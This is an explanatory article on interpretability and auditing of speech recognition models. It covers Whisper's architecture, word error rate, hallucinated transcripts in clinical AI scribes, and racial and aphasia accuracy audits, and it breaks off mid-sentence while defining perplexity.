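# Post-hoc explanation of speech recognition models and its role in responsible deployment

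## Speech recognisers and what it means to explain one

Speech recognisers convert live or recorded speech into text. Dictation software, live captions, voice assistants and meeting transcripts depend on them. Nearly all current systems use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers (its weights) that engineers set by training it on recordings and transcripts. Engineers don't write a rule into the network for telling "fifteen" from "fifty", so there is no rule to look up when the transcript has the wrong one. Post-hoc explanation means examining a model after training to find out why it behaves as it does.

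Accountability is part of the case for these methods. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for text models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) argued that testers cannot foresee every way a model may fail. They concluded that quality checks should include explanations, and that a failure in a critical application calls for an explanation afterwards. Whether this reasoning applies to speech depends on what explanations of a recogniser can show, which depends on how a recogniser works.

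### From sound to text

Suppose someone takes a second and a half to say "I'd like an apple" into a phone. The microphone records a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings. Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released for public download in 2022, uses 16,000 readings a second, so it receives this sentence as 24,000 numbers.

The next step turns the numbers into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency carries at each moment. Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), does this by sliding a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps. At each step it measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. The apple sentence fills about 150 columns of the spectrogram, one for each step.

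Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and pads shorter recordings with silence. Its encoder is the half of the network that turns audio into internal vectors. The encoder's first layers reduce the 3,000 columns for each 30 seconds to 1,500, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper that adapts Whisper to follow one chosen speaker. The encoder is a Transformer, a design in which each position can draw on information from every other position through a mechanism called attention. In the largest Whisper model, the encoder has 32 layers and outputs one vector of 1,280 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so about 75 vectors cover the apple sentence. Because of attention, a vector from the middle of "apple" may also carry information about the word "like", the speaker's accent or a humming refrigerator.

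The decoder then writes the text, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It starts from a few control tokens that fix the language, the task (transcribing or translating) and whether to add timestamps. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes as

P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

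Here yᵢ is the next token, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written, h stands for the encoder's audio vectors and c for the prompt. Before writing each token, the decoder weighs the audio vectors in a step called cross-attention. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". After "I'd like an", for example, English grammar alone makes a noun starting with a vowel likely. Both the sound and the preceding text then support "apple", and the transcript doesn't show how much each contributed.

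### Other designs

A growing number of recognisers replace Whisper's purpose-built decoder with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. It combines an encoder that starts out as a copy of Whisper's with a language model called Qwen-7B, and has 8.2 billion parameters in total. The encoder produces one vector for about every 40 milliseconds of audio. These vectors precede the text in the language model's input, as though they were earlier words.

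In Whisper, information passes from audio to text through cross-attention layers, so researchers can examine that flow separately. When a model instead takes audio vectors as part of its input, the same attention layers combine information within the audio, within the text and between the two. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) also describes a compromise that puts cross-attention layers in front of an existing language model.

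The newest systems also accept more kinds of text as input. The decoder described in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (October 2026) can receive earlier transcripts, a list of "hotwords" such as product names, and an instruction to polish the wording. A word in its output may therefore come from the audio, the earlier transcripts, the hotword list or the polishing.

An older family of recognisers works frame by frame. Before single networks took over, engineers built hybrid systems from a separate acoustic model, pronunciation dictionary and language model, and could read off the score each part gave a candidate word. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) was one of the first methods to put the whole task into one network, at first a recurrent one, which processes the sound in sequence. In the CTC models of *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages,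 a single linear layer sits on top of the encoder. For every short stretch of sound, such a layer scores each possible symbol and a "blank". Software then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so a a p – p l l e (where – is the blank) becomes "apple", with both p's kept because a blank separates them.

CTC produces all its symbols at once, and none depends on the one before it. According to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), this is why CTC systems often need a separate language model to compete. CTC also gives a rough timeline of where in the recording each letter was produced, but the encoder vector at that point can still carry information from elsewhere in the recording. The transducer, a related design, also moves along the audio but adds a small network that tracks the text so far.

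Older designs are still in use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 74 open models in March 2026 in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a running comparison of recognisers. Of these, 32 had a Transformer decoder, 26 used CTC, 12 had a language model as decoder and 8 were transducers, with a few hybrids counted twice. CTC is still used because it is fast. One of NVIDIA's CTC models processed audio at 2,730 times real time, against 146 for Whisper's Large v3 on the same hardware, with almost the same error rate on English. Six of the ten most accurate systems had a language model as decoder.

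### Word error rate

The error rate in these comparisons is the word error rate, or WER. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the recogniser transcribes "I'd like an apple" as "I like apple", a sentence pair from *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023). The recogniser has made one substitution ("I" for "I'd"), one deletion ("an") and no insertions. The speaker said four words, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%.

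That figure depends on how the evaluator treats contractions. If the evaluator's software first expands "I'd" to "I would", the speaker counts as having said five words, two of which are missing, and the WER falls to 40% with no change in the audio or the output. Radford and colleagues wrote such software, called a text normaliser, because plain WER penalised Whisper for harmless differences of style. On several datasets it cut the WER by up to half, usually because of quirks such as the spacing of contractions. They also warned that they might have fitted the normaliser to Whisper's transcription style. Srivastav and colleagues use a similar one that also removes filler words, so leaving out every "um" does not raise a recogniser's WER on their leaderboard.

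For the same reason, results from different tests are not directly comparable. The best average on that leaderboard in March 2026 was 5.42%. In September 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported a figure of 1.7% from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that keeps its own index. The difference between the two figures is therefore weak evidence of how much speech recognisers improved in those six months.

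Some limitations of WER matter more for deployment. It weights every word equally, so writing "fifty" for "fifteen" in a prescription counts the same as writing "a" for "an". The rate can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. It is also undefined for a silent recording, which has no spoken words to divide by, yet silence is where a recogniser may hallucinate, writing fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio.

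### Two senses of "black box"

People call recognisers black boxes for two reasons, and the remedies differ.

The first sense of "black box" is lack of access. A customer of OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe sends an audio file and the model's name to the company's servers and receives text. OpenAI's *Migrating from Whisper to GPT Transcribe* shows this exchange in a few lines of code. The company keeps the weights private, and providers often keep the design private too. In Srivastav and colleagues' results, the encoder and decoder columns are blank for the closed services, so an outsider cannot tell whether such a service resembles Whisper, Qwen2-Audio or something else. Wu and colleagues use "blackbox" in this sense, defining it as "inaccessible internal state".

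The second sense of "black box" is a lack of understanding. Anyone can download Whisper and print all 1.55 billion parameters of its largest version, but they still won't know why it wrote "apple". Madsen and colleagues remark that to "simply print all weights" would technically explain the entire model, at the lowest possible level of abstraction. They call text models black boxes in this sense because of their complexity. Later in the same survey, they also use the term for methods that only run the model, which is a matter of access, so readers have to check which meaning applies.

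A vendor can end the first kind of opacity with a contract, but the second remains after full disclosure, and only research reduces it. Access can also be partial. Madsen and colleagues rank explanation methods by the information they use. Some need only the model's outputs, while others also need the training data, the gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output), or every weight and operation.

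Instead of explaining a finished model, developers can build one that people can understand from the start. Madsen and colleagues call such models intrinsically interpretable. One of their examples answers questions about a text by assembling a small readable program, something like "find these passages, filter them, take the largest number". A person can read this program and still not know how the network carries out each step. Madsen and colleagues also quote Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". The hybrid recognisers were intrinsically interpretable to some degree, but the field moved away from them.

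Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of working on existing models without changing their accuracy. The standing objection is that nobody designed these networks to be explained, and that a method may produce a tidy but false explanation.

### What an explanation may be about

Explaining a speech recogniser can mean different things. A court reporter who finds "fifty" where the witness said "fifteen" may want to know which sound produced the word. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation of a single case like this a local explanation. It is usually a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Investigators can compute these scores by masking parts of the audio and checking how the transcript changes, or by using gradients if they have the model's weights.

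A researcher may instead ask what the model represents, such as whether its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input) contain information about the speaker's accent or the difference between speech and music. A simple classifier called a probe can often detect such properties from the activations. Detecting accent this way does not show that accent affects the transcript. To test that, an engineer has to change something inside the network and see whether the text changes. The same method can be used to find the component behind a particular error. It requires the model's weights and the ability to run a modified copy.

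Many people who deploy or regulate these systems most need to know which speakers the model fails. Finding out requires recordings from different groups of speakers and correct transcripts to compare, but no access to the model's internals. An overall WER can hide these differences. If 90% of the words in a test come from speakers with a 4% error rate and 10% from speakers with a 24% error rate, the overall rate is only 6%. Comparing error rates by group shows which speakers are affected, but not why. An attribution for one recording may provide a reason, if it works, but cannot show that the problem affects a whole group.

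Madsen and colleagues also describe an intermediate level, explaining a whole output class, such as everything a model labels as a positive review. Speech recognition has no good counterpart, because a recogniser has as many possible outputs as there are sentences.

### Why a transcript is harder to explain than a label

Most explanation methods were developed for models that return a label, such as "cat" or "positive". The explainer alters the input many times and records whether the label stays the same. LIME, one of the best-known methods, then fits a linear formula that predicts the label from the alterations. Wu and colleagues point out that such a formula cannot predict a sentence of varying length, so they first had to label each transcript "correct" or "incorrect".

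Explaining a transcript requires deciding what counts as correct. With part of the audio masked, the recogniser may return "I like apple". Under a strict WER test this is a different transcript, but under a comparison of meanings it may well count as the same. Wu and colleagues offered both tests, each with a threshold that the user sets. The explanation therefore depends partly on a tolerance that a person chose, which has no equivalent when the output is the label "cat". A loose threshold seems fine for a shopping list but probably not for a sworn statement.

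Each token the decoder writes also depends on the tokens before it. If masking the sound of "an" leads the decoder to write "a", the next word may change from "apple" to "pear" even though the sound of "apple" is intact. An investigator can hold the earlier tokens fixed and study one word by itself, or let the decoder run freely and study the whole sentence. The two methods can give different answers about the same stretch of audio. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examined the influence of context using recordings in which a synthetic voice says "white lice" where a reader would expect "white rice". If the output has "rice", a map of the audio alone would leave out part of the cause. The cause can even lie outside the recording under study, since Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to take account of text from the previous segment.

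Sound also lacks natural units. Deleting a word from a written review is a meaningful change, but each of the 24,000 readings in the apple sentence lasts a sixteenth of a millisecond and means nothing by itself. Wu and colleagues compare these readings to the pixels of an image, which also mean nothing individually, and for that reason they borrowed their methods from image research. They cut the audio into frames of 512 readings, or 32 milliseconds, which is still shorter than most speech sounds. The author of an explanation has to choose the pieces, such as fixed slices, phonemes, whole words or patches of the spectrogram, and the explanation can only identify pieces of that kind.

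### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

Making an explanation involves many choices, so a reader needs ways to judge the result. Three properties matter, and an explanation can easily have some without the others.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Suppose a saliency map, which shows attribution scores over the audio, marks the last 400 milliseconds of the apple sentence as the source of "apple". If the model still transcribes "apple" when that stretch is silenced, because it can infer the word from the preceding ones, the map is unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues call this kind of check against the model "functionally-grounded" evaluation.

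Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A phonetician would accept a map that highlights the frequencies typical of the vowel in "apple" and distrust one that highlights the hum of a refrigerator. But if the training recordings happened to link the hum to kitchens and food, the second map might be the one that reflects what the model actually uses. The nearest term in Madsen and colleagues' survey is "human-grounded", which is somewhat broader because it also covers whether people can use an explanation.

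A method is reliable if repeating the measurement under similar conditions gives the same result. Many masking methods choose at random which frames to silence, so two runs on the same recording can rank the frames differently. Wu and colleagues ran one of their three methods three times on each recording to get a reliable ranking.

An explanation can easily have two of these without the third. A program that always highlights the loudest part of a recording would be perfectly repeatable, and it would often look convincing because speech tends to be louder than the background, but its output would contain no information about the recogniser. Madsen and colleagues found no agreed way to measure the quality of explanations. They also noted that researchers rarely run the most demanding test, which is to see whether explanations improve the work of the people who would use them. For a recogniser,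 that might mean checking whether medical typists catch more errors with a saliency map than without one.

### A late start

Researchers applied explanation methods to speech later than to images and text. *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, a tutorial at the Interspeech conference in Rotterdam in August 2025, said speech technology had "lagged behind" the other two fields. Glazer and colleagues called the methods "underexplored" in speech recognition the same year. These judgements come from people who work on the problem and would like more research on it, but publication dates support them. Wu and colleagues presented their framework for explaining transcripts in 2023 and called it the first, whereas Madsen and colleagues had already published a long survey of methods for text in 2021.

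The difficulties with transcripts probably account for much of the delay. Most methods were designed to explain a label, and text, unlike audio, is already divided into words. The delay was also uneven. The tutorial's reading list has fifteen works on analysing internal representations, most of them about speech models and one from as early as 2020, but only one work that explains a transcript by altering the audio, which is Wu and colleagues' own. The list is selective, but this imbalance is what one would expect, since reading a property off a layer gives a label and so avoids the difficulty of explaining a whole sentence.

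Meanwhile, the recognisers have changed. Wu and colleagues tested their methods on Google's service and two older systems, Sphinx and DeepSpeech. Glazer and colleagues studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. None of these systems takes hotwords and polishing instructions the way Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR does, so anyone deploying a system of that kind has to check whether the earlier findings hold for it.

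## Invented text and other errors in deployed transcription

Speech recognition models make several kinds of error, and each needs a different explanation. If a model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", an investigator may be able to trace the error to a sound in the recording, but there is no such sound to find when the model produces a sentence that nobody spoke.

### Kinds of recognition error

In ordinary mishearing, the recogniser writes a word that sounds like the spoken one. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of text that Whisper invented, gives the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". Most readers can correct that without help. A useful explanation would identify the stretch of sound behind the wrong word and what made it misleading, perhaps an accent, a noise or a clipped consonant. An engineer could then decide whether to pay for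 better microphones or more training recordings.

A model can also replace a clearly pronounced word with a more likely one, such as "white lice" with "white rice". Many medical terms could be confused this way. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a note-taking tool using both video and sound recorded the drug combination dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. The wrong entry looks as normal in a medication list as the right one, and the note doesn't show whether the sound, the video or the model's bias toward likely words produced it. A pharmacist investigating such an error, or a vendor wondering whether a list of drug names would prevent it, needs an explanation that separates those influences.

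Repetition loops are easier to notice. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, a speaker described Cinderella arriving at the ball, and Whisper added "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty." A loop often leaves the meaning intact. The people who need loops explained are mostly developers, who want to know why the decoder failed to stop.

The last kind of error is hallucination. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper followed a nearly correct transcription with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." A faithful explanation may have to show that no part of the audio supports the added sentence. This is hard for saliency maps to do because they always rank some part of the recording highest. A developer would want to know what in the network started the sentence. A doctor reading the transcript mainly needs a warning that nobody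 was speaking at that point, which a separate speech detector might provide without any explanation of the model.

Studies differ on whether loops count as hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues include them, whereas *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) treats looping as a separate error, so one study's hallucination rate may include errors that another's leaves out.

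### The "Careless Whisper" measurements

Koenecke and colleagues used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

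To find invented phrases, the researchers compared two runs, because inventions tended to change between runs while real speech came out the same. In the May run, Whisper followed the bread and peanut butter with instructions to dip two or three sticks in egg wash. Software picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and where Whisper had written more than the human transcriber. People then reviewed these segments and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since the search would miss any invention that came out identically both times.

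The researchers had set Whisper's randomness parameter to zero, so they took the variation in its output as a possible sign that the model relies too heavily on language modelling. A simpler possible explanation is that Whisper's decoding procedure, designed by Radford and colleagues, retries a passage with more randomness when the first attempt looks repetitive or improbable. This could produce varying text on these segments.

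The 187 segments yielded 312 hallucinated transcripts over the two runs. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful in at least one of three ways. Of the 312 transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and 8% contained false authority, such as "Thank you for watching!" or a link to a website. Whisper added that "he killed a number of people" to one speaker's hesitant account of a boy taking an umbrella. The researchers judged what the words could do if someone believed them, and did not track whether anyone acted on a transcript.

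Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses explained it. Aphasia recordings had no detectable voice for an average of 41% of their length, compared with 15% for control recordings. A statistical model linked a larger silent share to more hallucinations, while aphasia itself was not significant at the usual threshold. Within each group, however, the silent share differed only slightly between segments with and without hallucinations. For speakers with aphasia, it was 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in those without.

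*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, suggests that pauses are only part of the answer. The team used transcripts from October 2023 and longer stretches of speech. They confirmed 56 hallucinations in Whisper's output, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia, and this time aphasia remained a strong predictor after they accounted for pauses and background noise. They also made small edits to some recordings, such as adding seconds of silence, and Whisper then produced 85 hallucinated transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group. A hospital that treats stroke patients would want to know whether trimming silence would protect them. Correlations can't settle that, so an explanation would have to show how removing only the pause affects the invented text.

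The service has changed since these figures were collected. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance can't explain so large a drop because, judging by the counts, 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both spring runs. Nine of those 12 segments from December came from speakers with aphasia.

### Sounds without speech

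In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues believed that hallucination was specific to OpenAI, because they had found none in the output of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI for the same 187 segments. This test favored the other five services, since they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them. But Mei and colleagues ran all six services on their full set and also found hallucinations only in Whisper's output.

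More recent tests show that recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, includes a set of noise recordings for which the correct output is no text. A fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio wrote text for 35.5% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, and Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR for 25.2% each. The researchers assembled the set themselves, and their own system wrote text for only 4.5% of the files, so the comparison between systems deserves some caution. Whisper's faults may also spread to recognisers trained on its transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

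Hallucinations are easy to count in speech-free recordings because any text is an error. The rate varies greatly with the sounds chosen. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), an earlier study by Barański and colleagues found that Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often subtitle phrases, repeated acknowledgements or applause markers. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), the rate for the same model was 86.88% on the paper's test set. Neither figure measures how often the transcript of a recording that is mostly speech, such as a medical appointment, will contain an invented sentence.

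Why recognisers invent text is only partly understood. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a linguist's blog post, attributes the risk to single-network systems that go from sound to letters without a dictionary or other linguistic constraint. The post adds that the competing services probably work the same way, yet in 2023 those services did not show the fault. The general design is therefore not a sufficient explanation, and a developer would need a more specific one, such as the training data or how the decoder detects that nobody is speaking.

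### Whisper in hospitals

Invented text became a public issue on 26 October 2024, when the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. It reported that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected, and that a developer had found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

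Those are personal accounts without a published method, but they do not contradict the 1.4% rate, which applies to segments averaging ten seconds. A ten-minute recording contains 60 such segments, and if each had an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, 57% of such recordings would contain at least one. This estimate is rough because hallucinations probably cluster in difficult recordings.

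The investigation found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper and adapted to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI advised in its documentation against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could seriously affect outcomes. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that medical staff had to edit and approve each note. Nabla erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the transcript with what the patient had said.

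The Associated Press did not identify any patient harmed by a hallucination, and noted that the effects are hard to know because appointments are confidential. Its report is also not fully independent of the academic evidence, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both the report and *Careless Whisper*, and the Pulitzer Center supported both.

### From transcript to clinical note

Like a typical AI scribe, Nabla's product transcribes an appointment with a speech recogniser, then uses a language model to summarise the transcript in a clinical note. *For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that transcribing requires fidelity to what people said, while summarising requires judgement about what is relevant and what the note can safely omit. For example, an accurate transcript has to include a patient's remarks about the weather, though the note is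 probably better without them.

Most field evidence concerns the finished note. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase, using evidence from tests with two simulated doctor-patient conversations. According to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), a blog post about the audit, nine of the 20 products invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed important details about mental health. Some notes contained referrals for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and some named the wrong drug.

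Two conversations are too few to estimate how often any one product fails, but they show that approval did not guarantee accuracy. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and that they had no reports of patient harm, with roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considered the inaccuracies manageable with disciplined procurement and human review. The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an error that a doctor has approved looks like any other line in the patient's record, and no one can report it until someone suspects it.

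If a note contains a wrong drug name, the recogniser may have written it, or the language model may have changed a correct one. The same uncertainty applies to a case from England. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a patient whose record listed demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, although the scan had found "null demyelination". If the transcript contained the word "null", the recogniser was correct and explaining its behaviour would not help.

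An investigator first needs the transcript behind the note, and can compare the two without access to either network. Asking what in the audio or the recogniser caused the error makes sense only if the error is already in the transcript. Vendors would use the answer to decide which component to repair, and hospitals would use it to decide whether to change the microphones or the product.

The few studies that assess both the transcript and the note suggest that the quality of one does not reliably predict the quality of the other. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately. One product had an "excellent" transcript and a "good" note, while two others had a "good" transcript and an "excellent" note. All six products left something out. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted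 Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* called for tests of the recogniser's accuracy and of how its errors relate to errors in the note.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* followed 20 mistakes made by human interpreters in simulated appointments. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and another carried 12. Of the ten mistakes that concerned the patient's words, one scribe passed on eight and the other passed on all ten. This is only indirect evidence about recognition errors, since the interpreters made the mistakes, but it shows that the summarising stage removes some earlier mistakes and lets many through.

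Clinics usually have little besides the output to judge these tools by. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that independent validation is difficult because the products are proprietary, and the study relied on doctors auditing their own notes. Abridge, a large vendor, told reporters that it monitors clinicians' edits, ratings and comments, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Edits reveal only the errors that clinicians notice, so any they overlook are counted as correct text.

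### Social work and police interviews

Social workers in Britain have adopted similar tools quickly. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where she works, interviewed social workers and others in 17 authorities. They were mostly enthusiastic, because the tools left them more time with the people in their care. But they had also caught the tools producing "gibberish" in place of names and falsely reporting that someone was having suicidal thoughts.

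The study was small and did not measure error rates. Its most useful finding is that some social workers spent a few minutes on review and others spent hours, though all of them were fully responsible for the result. A false report of suicidal thoughts could affect a decision about a family, and it is unclear from the evidence whether the recogniser or the summariser produced it. The social worker needs to find out quickly whether the person said anything of the kind, which requires a link from the sentence in the report to the moment in the recording. A court might later ask why the tool wrote the sentence, which is harder to answer.

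There is less evidence from policing, and it mostly concerns recognition. Researchers at the University of York tested recognisers with police interviews in mind and found more errors, and more problematic ones, in transcripts of speakers with non-standard accents. For a suspect, an ordinary recognition error can be worse than an obvious hallucination, because a plausible wrong word may pass as an admission. A defence lawyer would want to know whether the audio supports the disputed word and which other words the recogniser ranked close to it. If a language model then drafts a police report from the transcript, the lawyer also needs the transcript itself, for the same reason as the hospital investigator.

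### When the recording is gone

Whisper gives invented sentences the same punctuation and grammar as real ones, and they often stay on topic, as with the butter and the mixing bowl. A plain-text transcript does not show how well the audio supported each word. Koenecke and colleagues observe that readers can usually recognise a mistranscription, but that an invented quotation can permanently change their impression of the speaker. Deaf readers of live captions are especially vulnerable. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told the Associated Press that deaf readers cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text".

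William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said of Nabla's deletion of audio recordings, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor who reviews a note the same afternoon can check it against memory, but is more likely to remember a diagnosis than a dosage mentioned in passing. A colleague who opens the record a year later has only the text.

Deleting the recording also prevents most kinds of explanation. Masking part of the audio, tracing gradients and reading the network's layers all require running the recogniser on the recording again, as does the comparison of two runs that Koenecke and colleagues used to find hallucinations. Without the recording, an investigator with full access to the weights could study how the model behaves on similar audio but could not establish why it produced a particular sentence.

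Keeping the recording raises privacy concerns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. A clinic could keep each recording until the doctor has approved the note, since checks are most likely to happen before then. Checking an error discovered months later would require keeping the recording longer.

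## Auditing a recogniser by querying it

An investigator who can't look inside a recogniser can still send it recordings and compare its output with what the speakers said. Researchers call this an audit. The auditor supplies new recordings, so the audit doesn't depend on whether a clinic kept a particular one. A well-designed audit can show which speakers a recogniser fails and rule out some possible causes of those failures.

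*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial services, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on the speech of Black and white Americans. Many later audits follow its procedure. Allison Koenecke later led the *Careless Whisper* study.

### Choosing the recordings

The audio came from two archives of interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed. The 73 Black speakers lived in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. To varying degrees, they spoke African American Vernacular English, which has its own patterns of pronunciation and grammar. The 42 white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California.

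Ideally the groups differ only in the characteristic under study. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds, left out the interviewer's voice, and matched the snippets on the speaker's age and gender and on snippet length. This gave them 2,141 snippets for each group, 19.8 hours in all. Length is worth matching because it affects accuracy by itself. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) found that, leaving aside speech disorders, sentences of fewer than five words had higher error rates on every system tested. A group that gives short answers could therefore look harder to recognise than it is.

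Matching can't remove differences between the archives. All the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, so some of the gap might reflect region. The Princeville interviews were also recorded on cassette tape in 2004, whereas the other sites used digital recorders.

To check whether dialect mattered, a linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 snippets. Princeville had 0.19 features per word, Washington 0.088 and Rochester 0.047. The median error rates followed the same order, at 38%, 31% and 20%, and Rochester's was close to Sacramento's 18%. Old tapes may have raised Princeville's error rate, but they can't explain Washington's.

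### Scoring the transcripts

The auditor next compares each machine transcript with a human one and computes the WER for each group. Koenecke and colleagues found an average WER across the five services of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

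Averages understate how many transcripts were unusable. If a transcript with a WER above 50% counts as unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Small scoring decisions can change an audit's result. The researchers removed sounds such as "um" and "mhm" from both transcripts because the services treat them differently. In a medical appointment, though, "mhm" may be the patient's answer. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* describes evaluations in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases. An audit that deletes these sounds before scoring will miss that failure.

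Mei and colleagues audited six services on speakers with aphasia, cleaning the same transcripts in several ways. With minimal cleaning, Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service. After they also removed word fragments and repetitions, Amazon's was significantly more accurate. A stroke clinic might reasonably choose either, depending on what the transcripts are for. All six people with aphasia whom the researchers asked preferred the most heavily cleaned version, but a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may need every repetition.

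A group can also be too broad. Mei and colleagues measured an average WER across the services of 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe. The ranking for the most severe type is based on only 12 speakers, but it shows why a clinic can't choose a service for its patients from a single figure for "aphasia".

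The number of speakers usually limits the precision of an audit more than the hours of audio. Koenecke and colleagues gave a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the Black speakers' WER. This seems to treat the 2,141 snippets as independent, although a recogniser that makes errors on one of a person's snippets will probably make them on the next. If the 73 speakers' individual error rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error would be 12/√73, or about 1.4 points. A gap of 16 points is large enough to be convincing with either standard error, but a gap of 3 points might not be. Mei and colleagues allowed for the dependence between snippets by grouping each participant's recordings in their statistical model.

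### Separating pronunciation from wording

At the time, services generally still had separate acoustic and language models, and either could have caused the racial gap. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the models, so they looked for evidence in the outputs.

The researchers tested whether Black speakers used words missing from the services' vocabularies. They rebuilt a partial vocabulary for each service by listing every word that appeared in its transcripts. These lists included between 98% and 99% of the words spoken by each group.

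Another possibility was that the language models were worse at predicting how Black speakers put words together. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which for a text of N words x₁ … x_N is

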